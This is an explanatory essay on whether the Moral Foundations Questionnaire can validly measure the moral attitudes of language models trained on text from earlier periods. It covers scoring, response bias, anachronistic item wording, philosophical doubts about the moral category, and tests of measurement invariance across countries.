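# Using modern moral questionnaires on language models of earlier periods

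## What moral questionnaires measure and what a historical language model is

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next. In the past few years, several research groups have built historical language models, which they train to represent text of an earlier period. Some researchers now give these models moral questionnaires. A well-known one is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which has 30 items and scores a person's concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists have used it in hundreds of studies of living people.

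Suppose a researcher gives the MFQ to a model trained only on text from before 1900 and to a present-day model, and the historical model scores lower on fairness. The gap could mean that people in the nineteenth century cared less about fairness, or it could reflect which books libraries kept and scanned, or how a small model handles a six-point answer scale. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how the questionnaire turns answers into a score and how a model comes to give an answer.

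### How the MFQ produces a score

Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek wrote the 30-item version of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, dated July 2008. It has two parts. In the first, respondents rate how relevant fifteen considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One consideration is "Whether or not someone acted unfairly." In the second, they rate their agreement with fifteen statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement is "Justice is the most important requirement for a society."

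Each part also has one unscored item to catch people who are not paying attention. The one in the first part concerns whether someone was good at math. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) used the two items to screen a British sample of 2,271 people and kept 2,039.

Each of the five foundations gets three items from each part, so six in all, and the foundation score is the mean of the six answers. Here is an invented respondent's fairness score, with the items shortened:

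| Fairness item | Part | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Some people received different treatment | Relevance | 3 |
| Someone acted unfairly | Relevance | 5 |
| Someone lost his or her rights | Relevance | 4 |
| Laws should above all treat everyone fairly | Agreement | 4 |
| Justice matters most for a society | Agreement | 4 |
| It is wrong that rich children inherit and poor children do not | Agreement | 1 |

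The six answers add up to 21, for a mean of 3.5. This is close to the average for politically moderate Americans, which the self-scoring sheet lists as a sum of 20.5, or about 3.4 per item. If the same person had answered 4 on inheritance, the mean would have been 4.0, so a half-point gap between two people, or two models, can come from a single opinion about inherited wealth.

Scoring conventions also vary. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* coded the answers from 1 to 6, so the respondent above would score 4.5 for the same opinions.

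### Constructs, validity and instrument artifacts

Psychologists use questionnaire scores to study a construct, the unobserved attitude or trait that they hope the questions measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance." The words "of people" matter a good deal when the test-taker is a computer program. In the paper's account, a construct also implies predictions about how someone who has the attribute will, with some probability, act in a given situation. One of its examples is a scale of attitudes toward the church, on which churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. If they hadn't, there would have been strong reason to doubt that the scale measured attitudes toward the church.

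Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score, so the MFQ can be valid for one purpose and not for another. There is a fair amount of evidence for interpreting the scores of living respondents. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which people with higher fairness scores valued social justice more and were less inclined to social dominance, while people with higher purity scores tended to be more sensitive to disgust and to attend religious services more. But the paper's new 36-item questionnaire, the MFQ-2, scores two kinds of fairness separately, equality (the same treatment and shares for all) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). A low score on the original fairness scale was therefore already ambiguous for humans.

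All of those correlations come from people, so they don't directly support treating a model's fairness score as a measure of anyone's concern for fairness. A researcher who wants to interpret the score that way needs new evidence. It might help, for instance, to show that models with higher fairness scores also rate concrete cases of unequal treatment as worse, or that the scores match differences between periods that historians have established by other means.

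An instrument artifact is a difference in scores that comes from the wording, format or scoring of the questions and not from a difference in attitudes. The shift from 3.5 to 4.5 above is a trivial one. A more worrying kind is response bias, the habit of answering toward one end of a scale whatever the item says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write an answer x as

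x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the respondent's bias, and k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one. (For a scale of anxiety, "I worry about things" is ordinary and "I keep my cool" is reversed.) Ordinary items then average θ + b, and reversed items average 2m − θ + b. Half the difference between the two averages, added to the midpoint, gives the trait. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives the bias.

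Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item personality inventory answered by 56 instruction-tuned models and 20,993 people. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item. The proprietary models, which were the most capable, showed less bias than the open ones, but still more than people by the fairest comparison.

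That study did not include the MFQ, but the same algebra applies. None of the MFQ's thirty scored items is reversed, so every foundation score estimates θ + b, and the six answers behind it cannot separate the two. A language model that always answered 3 would score 3.0 on every foundation. Human answers have this problem too. Zakharin and Bates found that a good statistical model of human MFQ answers needed a general factor running through all the items, which may be acquiescence.

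This suggests an early check on the imaginary pre-1900 model. If it scores lower than the present-day model on all five foundations by about the same amount, response bias is the likely explanation. If it scores lower on fairness and higher on authority, a uniform bias cannot fully explain the difference, because it cancels out when one foundation's score is subtracted from another's. The wording of particular items could still explain the pattern.

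Familiarity with the test is another possible artifact. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presented models with items from value and personality questionnaires and found that models can infer from the wording alone which construct an item targets. Consistent answers may therefore reflect recognition of the test rather than a stable disposition. A present-day model's training text very probably includes the MFQ and many articles about it, whereas a pre-1900 model's training text cannot include either and probably contains few if any six-point rating scales. The same item may thus work differently in the two models, which would violate measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire relates to its construct in the same way in every group compared.

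A gap in fairness scores has three possible sources. People of the period may have held a different attitude, which the model learned from their writing. The model may have been trained on an unusual selection of texts, so that its score reflects which texts libraries kept more than what the public thought. Or the questionnaire itself may have produced the gap. All three can operate at once, and we can't tell from a single score how much each contributed.

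### Three ways to obtain a period voice

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the token that actually follows gets a higher probability next time. Repeating this over billions of tokens produces a base model, which only continues text. A base model given an MFQ item may well produce a second item, or a paragraph of an essay on justice. To get an answer, researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to the digits 0 to 5, or they can train it further on examples of questions and instructions with suitable responses, which makes it an instruction-tuned model.

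That second step is awkward for a model of the past because the examples usually come from living annotators or present-day models, which bring in knowledge or usage from after the cutoff date, known as leakage. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took care to avoid it. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English printed or recorded between 1700 and 1913. For its instruction tuning, they accepted a response only if its words occurred in a pre-1913 source passage or on a short list of function words. But they had Claude Opus, a present-day model, write the instructions for their basic set of 1,000 examples, so half of each exchange is modern text, although human reviewers checked the results for leaks.

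TypewriterLM was trained from scratch, using only text from before its cutoff date. Two other methods need less training. Researchers can fine-tune a present-day model by training it further on period text, though it keeps what it learned from modern text. Or they can role-prompt a present-day model by instructing it to answer as someone from an earlier period.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried all three methods on books from 1905 to 1914. They trained GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million parameters, from scratch on books from 1880 to 1914. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand period passages, and they prompted GPT-4o with a passage and its date, asking it to continue in the same style. A separate program then estimated the date of each continuation, and they compared the spread of estimated dates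 with that for real passages, using a measure on which 0 means identical. GPT-1914 scored 0.006 and the fine-tuned model 0.002. The prompted model scored much worse, at 0.310, and giving it twenty sample passages instead of one did not help (0.350).

Expert readers were harder to fool than the text-dating program. They saw four answers to a question and had to pick the one from a real period book. They picked the real one 56 percent of the time, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's 30 percent and GPT-4o's 10 percent, with the rest going to an untuned GPT-4o-mini. The experiment did not include GPT-1914, so it doesn't show how a model trained from scratch would have done. It does show that fine-tuning can get the style roughly right while leaving something noticeably modern in the content. This is harder to spot in a questionnaire, where each answer is a single digit and a 4 from a role-prompted model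 looks the same as a 4 from a model trained from scratch.

Role prompts suppress modern knowledge better when a question asks about it directly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompts that told three models to behave as if their knowledge stopped at an earlier date. The prompts worked for about 82.5 percent of direct factual questions but only 19.2 percent of questions where a later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if it were 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because nobody knew then that a pandemic would delay them. Moral questions seem closer to the indirect kind. No MFQ item mentions twentieth-century civil rights legislation, but that history plausibly affects how a modern model rates the denial of someone's rights.

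These figures will probably improve. Two models built to reason step by step scored between 48 and 72 percent on the indirect questions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found its largest gains on these questions, using prompts that have the model recall relevant knowledge first. Better performance on dated events would still be weak evidence about moral attitudes, because attitudes have no date to check.

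Training from scratch removes most of this problem but brings others. Old books come with modern additions, such as library stamps and catalog notes, and Luo and colleagues point to an earlier model of nineteenth-century London text that still printed "Digitized by Google." Models trained from scratch on old text are also weaker. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, GPT-1900 (3.3 billion parameters, text up to 1900) got 36.7 percent right in their tests, while Qwen3-4B, a present-day base model of similar size, got 77.4 percent. Some of that gap must come from modern content in the questions, but some surely reflects weaker ability, and a model's answer to a question it cannot follow does not express an attitude. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff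 date. Comparing a pre-1900 model with a present-day one raises the same difficulty, since the two will usually also differ in size, text quality and instruction tuning.

### Why a model's answer differs from a respondent's

A person who circles 4 on a questionnaire is reporting a view, sincerely or not, whereas a model's 4 comes from a probability distribution that it learned from many writers. Suppose that for the item on justice a model gives the answer 1 a probability of 0.42, the answer 4 a probability of 0.38, and each of the other four answers a probability of 0.05. A researcher who records the most probable answer gets 1, one who averages over the distribution gets 2.4, and one who samples ten answers gets mostly 1s and 4s. The result therefore depends on which method the researcher chooses.

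Such a distribution depends on how much each writer contributed to the training text, so it does not show that 42 percent of past writers took one side and 38 percent the other. A prolific author counts for more than one who published a single pamphlet, and most people of the period published nothing. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 percent of TypewriterLM's training text, and records of court proceedings make up 0.07 percent. *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well models write from a stated historical position, raises two further doubts. A model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them, and compressing many documents into one model may flatten the differences between their writers.

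The spread of the probabilities is hard to interpret for the same reason. A split between 1s and 4s in a survey means that respondents disagreed, but in a model it may mean either that the writers disagreed or that the training text contained little to indicate which digit should follow a sentence about justice.

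## Modern assumptions in the items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

One MFQ item is about whether it is better to be a "team player" than to express oneself. In 1800 a team was usually a set of horses or oxen, and to express oneself was to put one's meaning into words. A model trained only on text from before 1800 would still assign probabilities to the digits 0 to 5 after this item, so a researcher could record a loyalty score even if the model had not learned the modern meanings of these phrases.

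Most of the items are less obviously dated than this one, but they still rest on assumptions that a present-day respondent rarely notices. Here are eight of them, with what a respondent has to take for granted in order to answer as the psychologists intended:

| Fragment of the item | Foundation | What an answer takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| "denied his or her rights" | Fairness | Individuals, women included, hold rights |
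| "the government makes laws" | Fairness | A government owes everyone equal treatment |
| "rich children inherit" | Fairness | Inheritance could be an injustice |
| "my country's history" | Loyalty | The respondent belongs to one nation with a shared past |
| "team player" | Loyalty | Fitting into a group competes with self-expression |
| "different roles to play" | Authority | People can reasonably disagree about the roles of the sexes |
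| "even if no one is harmed" | Purity | Harm is the usual reason for condemning an act |
| "Chastity" | Purity | Sexual restraint is a virtue that one may rate high or low |

The meaning of an answer about rights or equal treatment depends largely on whom the respondent includes. An English judge in 1800 could sincerely answer 5, "extremely relevant", to the item on the denial of someone's rights, while holding that a married woman had no right to most property of her own. Parliament gave English wives that right in full only in 1882. A present-day respondent who also answers 5 agrees with the judge about the principle but disagrees about whom it covers, and their scores don't show the disagreement. So the questionnaire can hide a real difference between periods as well as produce a false one.

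The item on national pride poses a different problem because it was written for people, who usually have one country. A model trained on a large library of English books has learned from both British and American writers, who took pride in different histories.

The instruction at the head of the first part matters more than any single item because fifteen scored answers depend on it. To rate the relevance of a consideration, a respondent needs a general category of right and wrong and a way of thinking in which people weigh separate considerations against each other. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* includes whether someone acted in a way "that God would approve of" as one of these considerations and counts it toward purity. A devout writer of 1700 might have seen God's approval as what made cruelty and unfairness wrong, rather than as a separate consideration alongside them. Such a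 writer could only answer 5, the same answer as a churchgoer today who treats God's approval as one important consideration among others.

### Inheritance, chastity and disgust in older texts

The inheritance item suits earlier periods surprisingly well, although it looks like the most modern of the eight. William Blackstone, in the second volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1766), described the inheritance of property by children as a political arrangement that long custom had led people to mistake for a natural one. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine proposed a charge on estates at death that would pay everyone fifteen pounds at age twenty-one. John Stuart Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), wanted to limit how much any one person could inherit. The word therefore already had its present meaning, and the issue was open to dispute for at least a century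 before 1900. A reader of the time might have thought first of a different grievance, that English land passed to the eldest son if the owner left no will, but the item's contrast between rich and poor children is clear enough.

The word "chastity" once covered faithful marriage as well as abstinence, but many people today would take it to mean having no sex at all. Jeremy Taylor's devotional manual *Holy Living* (1650) divided chastity into abstinence, for virgins and widows, and continence, for the married, so a faithful wife with six children was chaste. Writers of the period argued about who had to be chaste, and why. David Hume, in the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), explained the stricter rule for women as a convention that assured men that their children were their own. Mary Wollstonecraft, in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), complained that men paid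 chastity little respect. The MFQ item, however, is only about whether chastity is important and valuable, which few writers then denied in print.

The meaning of "disgusting" has also changed, though less noticeably. Samuel Johnson's *Dictionary* (1755) defined disgust as an aversion of the palate, and also as ill humor or offense. In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), Mr. Darcy's manners at a ball give the company "a disgust," because he is haughty and will dance with hardly anyone. A reader of that time could take a sentence about disgusting behavior to cover rudeness, but the psychologists wrote the item to measure concern for purity. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a table tracing the purity foundation to the need to avoid infectious disease, with waste products and diseased people as its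 original triggers. A model of 1813 that agreed strongly with the item might be reproducing a concern for good manners instead.

One item reads "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." The qualification recalls Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. The item makes most sense to someone who has met this view and is deciding whether to accept it. An earlier reader would understand the words but might wonder why the qualification was there.

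### Four ways for an item to fail

The phrase "team player" refers to nothing in the training text of a model of 1800, so the model's answer will probably reflect response bias or the surrounding words. A researcher can detect this failure fairly easily by counting how often a phrase occurs in the training text or by having the model use it in a sentence.

A shifted meaning, as with "disgusting," is harder to catch, because the model may confidently and consistently answer a different question from the one intended. Meanings can shift quickly. Atari and colleagues avoid the word "equity" for their proportionality scale because it has recently come to mean equal outcomes in some fields and social movements. In the equity theory of the 1960s, which they cite, it meant rewards in proportion to contributions. Someone who asked people about equity in 1965 and again today could record a large change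 in attitudes that was mostly a change in the word's meaning.

Some items fail to distinguish people within a period because nearly everyone agreed with them. The item about different roles for men and women, for example, would probably have drawn strong agreement from most published authors in 1800. It could still distinguish 1800 from today, which is enough for some purposes. But such agreement also narrows the range of possible scores. If everyone in a period answers 5 to two of the six authority items, no one's authority score can fall below 10/6, or about 1.7, even if they answer 0 to the other four. Language models raise a further problem because they learn from what people wrote, and people seldom argue for what nobody disputes. Wollstonecraft wrote a book about the position of women because she disagreed with the common view of it. A model may therefore have learned more from dissenters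 than their numbers would justify.

Finally, the questionnaire may have no item for something people of the period cared about. Honor is the clearest example. Before his duel with Aaron Burr in 1804, Alexander Hamilton wrote that his "religious and moral principles" opposed dueling, but that considerations of honor had kept him from refusing the challenge. No MFQ item is about honor, and none mentions lying. The table that Zangari and colleagues reproduce lists temperance, chastity, piety and cleanliness as virtues belonging to purity. Chastity has its own item and piety has at best the one about God's approval, but temperance has none, although nineteenth-century reformers organized mass campaigns for it. A missing concern doesn't affect the scores, so researchers have to find it by reading the period's texts rather than by checking the thirty answers.

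Writing more items would help, though perhaps not enough. Abend (2011), in *Thick Concepts and the Moral Brain*, criticizes experiments in moral psychology for testing only thin concepts, such as rightness and permissibility, and leaving out thick ones, such as dignity, integrity and pettiness. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Calling someone petty, for instance, describes their character and expresses disapproval. The MFQ does better, since it includes cruelty, loyalty and chastity, which are all thick. But Abend argues that thick concepts cast doubt on the idea of a universal, built-in moral capacity, so studying them would do more than fill a gap in the research. To answer an item on honor, for example, a respondent would need to know what a gentleman was expected to do when insulted, and that knowledge belonged to a particular society.

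### Whether every period had a category of moral wrong

Philosophers have raised a more basic doubt about the words "right," "wrong" and "moral" themselves. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, argued that the modern moral "ought" is left over from a way of thinking that most people have given up. In its ordinary use, "ought" concerns what is good or bad for a thing. A machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. Christianity, which took its ethical notions from the Torah, taught people to think of ethics as divine law. Over many centuries, "ought" acquired the sense of being bound by that law and came to imply an absolute verdict on an action, like a verdict of guilty. Many people later stopped believing in the lawgiver but kept using the word with its old force. Anscombe compared this to the notion "criminal" surviving after people had abolished and forgotten criminal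 law.

According to Anscombe, Aristotle had words for "unjust," "disgraceful" and "impious," but no general term corresponding to our "wrong." If she is right, the first half of the MFQ can't be put to a model of ancient Greek in any straightforward way. The consequences are much milder for English after 1700. Anscombe holds that Protestants had largely given up the divine law conception of ethics at the Reformation, and that Hume was already puzzling over the word it left behind in the eighteenth century. A model of nineteenth-century English would then use the same defective notion of "wrong" as the MFQ's present-day respondents, and this objection would apply equally to surveying those respondents.

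Irwin (2023), in *The Philosophy and History of the Moral 'Ought'*, rejects Anscombe's history. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas distinguished what the law constrains a person to give from what a person owes out of the rightness of virtue. Francisco Suárez, writing around 1600, held that divine law adds an obligation to an existing duty. Even theologians who thought that nothing was right independently of God's legislation treated "right" and "commanded by God" as two concepts, since they argued about how the two were related. Irwin also finds Anscombe's argument inconsistent, because the same concept cannot have survived from the Middle Ages if the medieval word had a definite content and the modern one has only what she calls "mesmeric force." The passages from Aquinas and Suárez seem hard to reconcile with her account, although they show how trained theologians used Latin, not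 how their parishioners talked. If Irwin is right, a question about moral duty would have made sense to at least some writers as early as the thirteenth century.

The philosopher Edouard Machery raises a different doubt, that the distinction between moral and other norms may itself be local. Machery's 2018 chapter in the *Atlas of Moral Psychology* is titled "Morality: A Historical Invention." Much of its argument, which is mainly directed at the work of the psychologist Elliot Turiel, already appears in Machery's *Delineating the Moral Domain* (2012). Turiel and colleagues told children about small transgressions and asked whether each act would still be wrong at another school, or if the teacher allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children distinguished moral from conventional wrongs by age four. They thought that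 hitting was wrong everywhere, whatever the rules, because it hurts, and that chewing gum in class was wrong only where a rule forbade it. Many researchers concluded that the human mind has a built-in category of moral wrong.

Machery thinks this neat result came from a narrow choice of examples. In one experiment, Kelly and colleagues (2007) described an officer who gives a drunken sailor five lashes, setting the story either three hundred years ago or in 2004. People tended to judge the whipping worse in the 2004 version, and some thought its wrongness depended on whether the authorities allowed it. So a harmful act failed two of Turiel's tests for a moral wrong. *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich, 2019) describes a study of seven societies, five of them small-scale, in which participants judged acts such as theft, perjury and wife battery less bad if they had happened long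 ago or far away. Machery also cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who found that every language has words for "ought," "good" and "bad," but that some lack words for "right" and "wrong," and some have no word for "moral."

Turiel's defenders have a reasonable answer to the whipping study. Paulo Sousa and colleagues obtained similar results but also asked participants to explain their judgments, and many appealed to the victim's consent or the usefulness of the act, not to convention. Machery replies that judging torture acceptable when authorized contradicts Turiel's prediction whatever reason people give, and that accepting such excuses would make the theory impossible to refute. That seems right, but the evidence shows only that Turiel's features do not reliably occur together, not that people invented morality at some date. In 2012 Machery called it only a "tantalizing possibility" that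 the distinction is not universal.

Some societies may have had norms without setting any of them apart as moral. This is a much bigger problem for the first part of the MFQ than for the second, because a respondent can agree that children should learn to respect authority without having any view on whether this is a moral matter. For English-language models, the main concern is that the moral category had different boundaries, rather than that it was missing. Francis Hutcheson was writing about a "moral sense" in 1725, and Hamilton clearly had the category in 1804, but he set honor against his moral principles. A model of the period might therefore rate honor as having little to do with right and wrong, even though men were prepared to die for it.

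### The case for evolved foundations

Haidt and Graham hold that the five foundations do not depend on any society's vocabulary. They describe these as sets of intuitions that evolution has made available to everyone and that each culture develops in its own way. To qualify as a foundation, a concern must be common in people's judgments of others' conduct, produce automatic emotional reactions, and be widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal. There should also be evidence that people are innately prepared to acquire it, and an existing evolutionary model that explains why.

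Atari and colleagues give an example from research by Richard Shweder and others in India, where Brahmins considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. This looks strange to most Western readers, but moral foundations theory connects it to an intuition about pollution that those readers also have. By the same reasoning, a psychologist could interpret strict Sabbath-keeping in 1700 as an expression of purity or authority, whatever the people who kept the Sabbath called it.

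Haidt (2008) complained that moral psychology had concentrated on individuals and neglected moralities that aim to protect groups, institutions and souls. The MFQ covers loyalty, authority and purity, so it is surely better suited to the morality of 1700 than a questionnaire that covers only harm and rights.

Moral foundations theory is not enough to justify using these thirty items on the past. It distinguishes the original triggers of a foundation from its current ones. For fairness, the original triggers include cheating and deception, while the table gives marital fidelity and broken vending machines as examples of current ones. Even if people in 1800 had the loyalty foundation, that would not show that the words "team player" would have triggered it. The list of foundations isn't settled either, since Atari and colleagues have already split fairness in two. Researchers need statistical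 tests across countries to determine whether even living populations share the same structure.

The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. Machery and Mallon (2010), in *Evolution of Morality*, distinguish three claims: that some components of moral psychology evolved, that the capacity for norms in general evolved, and that a specifically moral kind of judgment evolved. They find the first two fairly well supported and the third unsupported. So it is quite possible that people in every period have felt disgust, resented cheats and enforced norms, while only some of them classed these reactions and norms as "moral." That would justify asking people of any period about cheating, but not asking all of them how relevant cheating is to right and wrong.

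### Skinner's warning and the need for a common vocabulary

Historians made a similar argument long before anyone could give a language model a questionnaire. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, criticized scholars who read old texts expecting to find each author's contribution to a doctrine that interests them. For example, commentators had credited Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer, with a view on the separation of powers, a doctrine that took shape long after his death. Skinner argued that an account of what someone meant cannot be correct if that person could never have been brought to accept it.

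A researcher who scores a model's answers on the MFQ can easily break this rule. Suppose a model trained on texts from 1700 gets a high purity score because those texts condemn lewdness and blasphemy. The researcher might report that writers of 1700 were expressing a concern with purity rooted in the avoidance of disease. Many of those writers would have rejected this description, because they saw themselves as obeying God. The researcher could answer that the claim is about the psychological causes of their attitudes, not about what they meant. That is a fair answer, since people can be wrong about what causes their attitudes, but a questionnaire score isn't evidence about those causes.

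The main reply to Skinner is that nobody can compare two periods without some vocabulary that applies to both. Stich quotes the philosopher William Frankena, who argued in 1963 that one cannot tell whether the Navajo have a morality before forming some conception of what a morality is. Similarly, a researcher cannot find that people cared less about fairness in 1800 without deciding what counts as fairness in both periods. Anthropologists do this routinely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* gives a purely descriptive sense of the word, in which a society's morality is the code of conduct it actually puts forward, and a society can have a code without having a word for it. Skinner accepted much of this, granting that historians can only classify the unfamiliar in terms of the familiar, but he worried that their expectations would then determine what they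 found.

A researcher with a historical model could use the modern category to choose the topics and the period's own language to write the questions. For purity, the six ready-made items might be replaced with separate questions on drunkenness, blasphemy, Sabbath-breaking and unchastity, in words that occur often in the training text. The researcher could then test whether the answers correlate. Existing projects have taken simpler approaches. ProgressGym, which has models for nine centuries, filters for questions that its makers consider timeless. The team behind Talkie-1930, a model of 1930, rewrote opinion-poll items to suit the date.

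## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire across present-day countries

Psychologists faced a milder version of this problem when they translated the MFQ for people in other countries. Students in Nepal and Canada may understand a question about unnatural acts or national history differently, much as readers in 1800 and today would. But researchers can survey several hundred people from each living population and check whether the items work the same way in both. The original MFQ mostly fails this check across countries. Its successor, the MFQ-2, has passed a more lenient version of the check for five of its six foundations.

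### What each level of invariance permits

The tests rest on an equation for one person's answer to one item:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

The construct here is a person's unobserved concern for, say, fairness. The loading is how many points the answer rises when that concern rises by one point. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose concern is zero, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. Each item has its own intercept and loading, and tests of measurement invariance check whether these are the same in every group.

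Configural invariance requires only that the same items belong to the same constructs in each group, though the loadings may differ in size. When it holds, researchers can compare structure, such as whether people in both countries distinguish loyalty from authority.

Metric invariance requires equal loadings as well, and permits comparisons of how a construct relates to other variables. Take purity and church attendance. The intercept is the same for everyone in a group, so it cannot contribute to a covariance, and if the error is unrelated to attendance, then

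cov(answer, attendance) = loading × cov(construct, attendance)

With a loading of 1 in one country and 0.5 in another, the same link between purity and churchgoing would look half as strong in the second. With equal loadings, a difference in strength between the countries is real. (A correlation also depends on the amount of error, so covariances and regression slopes are safer to compare.)

Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. The average answer in a group is the intercept plus the loading times the group's average on the construct. For two groups with equal loadings, subtraction gives

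difference in average answers = difference in intercepts + loading × difference in average constructs

The first term disappears only when the intercepts are equal. Claiming that people in one country or century care less about fairness than people in another means comparing averages, which requires scalar invariance.

### A quarter of a point from one item

Suppose that Groups A and B have identical attitudes, with an average concern for fairness of 3.5, and that every item has a loading of 1 and an intercept of 0, except for the item about rich children's inheritance in Group B. People in that group read the item as an attack on parents who provide for their families, so its intercept there is −1.5. The other five items average 3.5 in both groups, but this one averages 2.0 in Group B. Group B's fairness score is therefore (5 × 3.5 + 2.0) / 6 = 3.25, a quarter of a point below Group A's,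 although the two groups are equally concerned about fairness.

The table adds two more groups with the same score:

| Group | True average concern | Five other items | Inheritance item | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B: one intercept 1.5 lower | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.25 |
| C: all six intercepts 0.25 lower | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| D: weaker concern for fairness | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

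A researcher can detect the problem in Group B because one item is out of line with the other five. Groups C and D give exactly the same answers, so no test on these six items can distinguish a group that uses the scale cautiously from one that cares less about fairness. Both would pass as invariant with Group A. Passing therefore rules out problems with particular items, but not a uniform response bias, which is common in language models.

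Validating the questionnaire separately in each group would not reveal the problem either. Everyone's fairness score in Group B falls by the same 0.25, so the correlations between fairness scores and other attitudes within that group don't change.

Researchers fit the equation to all groups at once, first with loadings and intercepts free to differ between groups, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts as well. They judge each version by fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which the items are unrelated, and by a common convention it should exceed .95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, with a penalty for complicated models, and should be below .06. If CFI falls by more than about .010 after a constraint is added, the constraint is probably false.

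### Two verdicts on the short form

Atari and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier as one reason for replacing the original MFQ. The study covered 8,055 people, mostly students, in 27 countries, from Tanzania and Nepal to Germany and the United States. They had answered the 20-item short form (four items per foundation) as part of a 2012 online survey. Iurino and Saucier divided the countries into three sets of nine so that they could correct the model using one set and test the correction on another.

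The standard model, which has one factor (a variable that statistically represents a construct) for each foundation, failed in all nine countries of the first set, including the United States. In each country, the estimated correlation between at least two factors was above 1.00, which is impossible and usually means that the answers contain fewer distinct factors than the model assumes. Iurino and Saucier then pooled the nine countries and rotated the factors toward the questionnaire's originally published loadings. Only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the foundation they were meant to measure.

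A revised model, which let some items belong to several foundations, ran in six of the nine countries in the second set. Here is how it fitted the 1,906 respondents from those six as the constraints became stricter:

| Held equal across countries | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (configural) | .870 | .065 |
| Loadings (metric) | .819 | .072 |
| Intercepts (scalar) | .621 | .100 |
| Error variances | .492 | .111 |

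The largest fall comes at the intercept step, which comparisons of averages depend on. In the third set, the same model ran in only two countries, Brazil and Singapore.

Some of this may be due to the modest samples (139 to 411 people per country), the fixed order of the items, and the use of only four items per foundation. But the same survey included the Social Axioms Survey, a questionnaire on general beliefs about how the world works, and the model for that questionnaire failed in this way in only two countries. Iurino and Saucier think this is because an international team developed the Social Axioms Survey from the start, whereas the MFQ was a Western product that researchers exported.

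A year earlier, Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They also used the short form, with data from 30 societies. They compared WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) with all the others and found the same five factors in both groups.

The two teams had similar data, but Iurino and Saucier tested whether the model fit each country separately, with a few hundred respondents at a time, while Doğruyol and colleagues compared two large blocs. Bigger samples make a complicated model easier to estimate, and a structure that is unclear in each country may show up in the average of fifteen. Blocs also hide differences among their members. Japan and Nigeria, for example, are very different societies, but both count as non-WEIRD in some classifications.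 Atari and colleagues object to the dichotomy for this reason and prefer to place societies on a continuum.

"Stable" also refers only to the configural level. Doğruyol and colleagues found that the items' loadings differed between the blocs, so metric invariance failed, and scalar invariance, which also requires equal loadings, could not hold. Atari and colleagues overstate the result by describing it as invariant. The teams disagree about whether the five foundations are visible everywhere, but neither result justifies ranking countries by their average MFQ scores.

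The five-factor model also failed in Belgium, a thoroughly WEIRD country, so cultural distance is not the whole explanation. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave the Dutch short form to 1,496 students in Ghent, a larger sample than any of Iurino and Saucier's. The model failed because the factors for fairness and purity were too highly correlated. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far the items on a scale agree with each other, ranged from .41 to .53 across the foundations, below the usual minimum of .70. The same students also answered a different questionnaire about the same five foundations, which asks how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog in the head. The five-factor model ran on those answers and fitted fairly well (CFI = .940). This suggests that much of the problem is in the MFQ's items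 and answer formats rather than in the idea of five foundations. De Buck and Pauwels advise researchers to stop using the short form.

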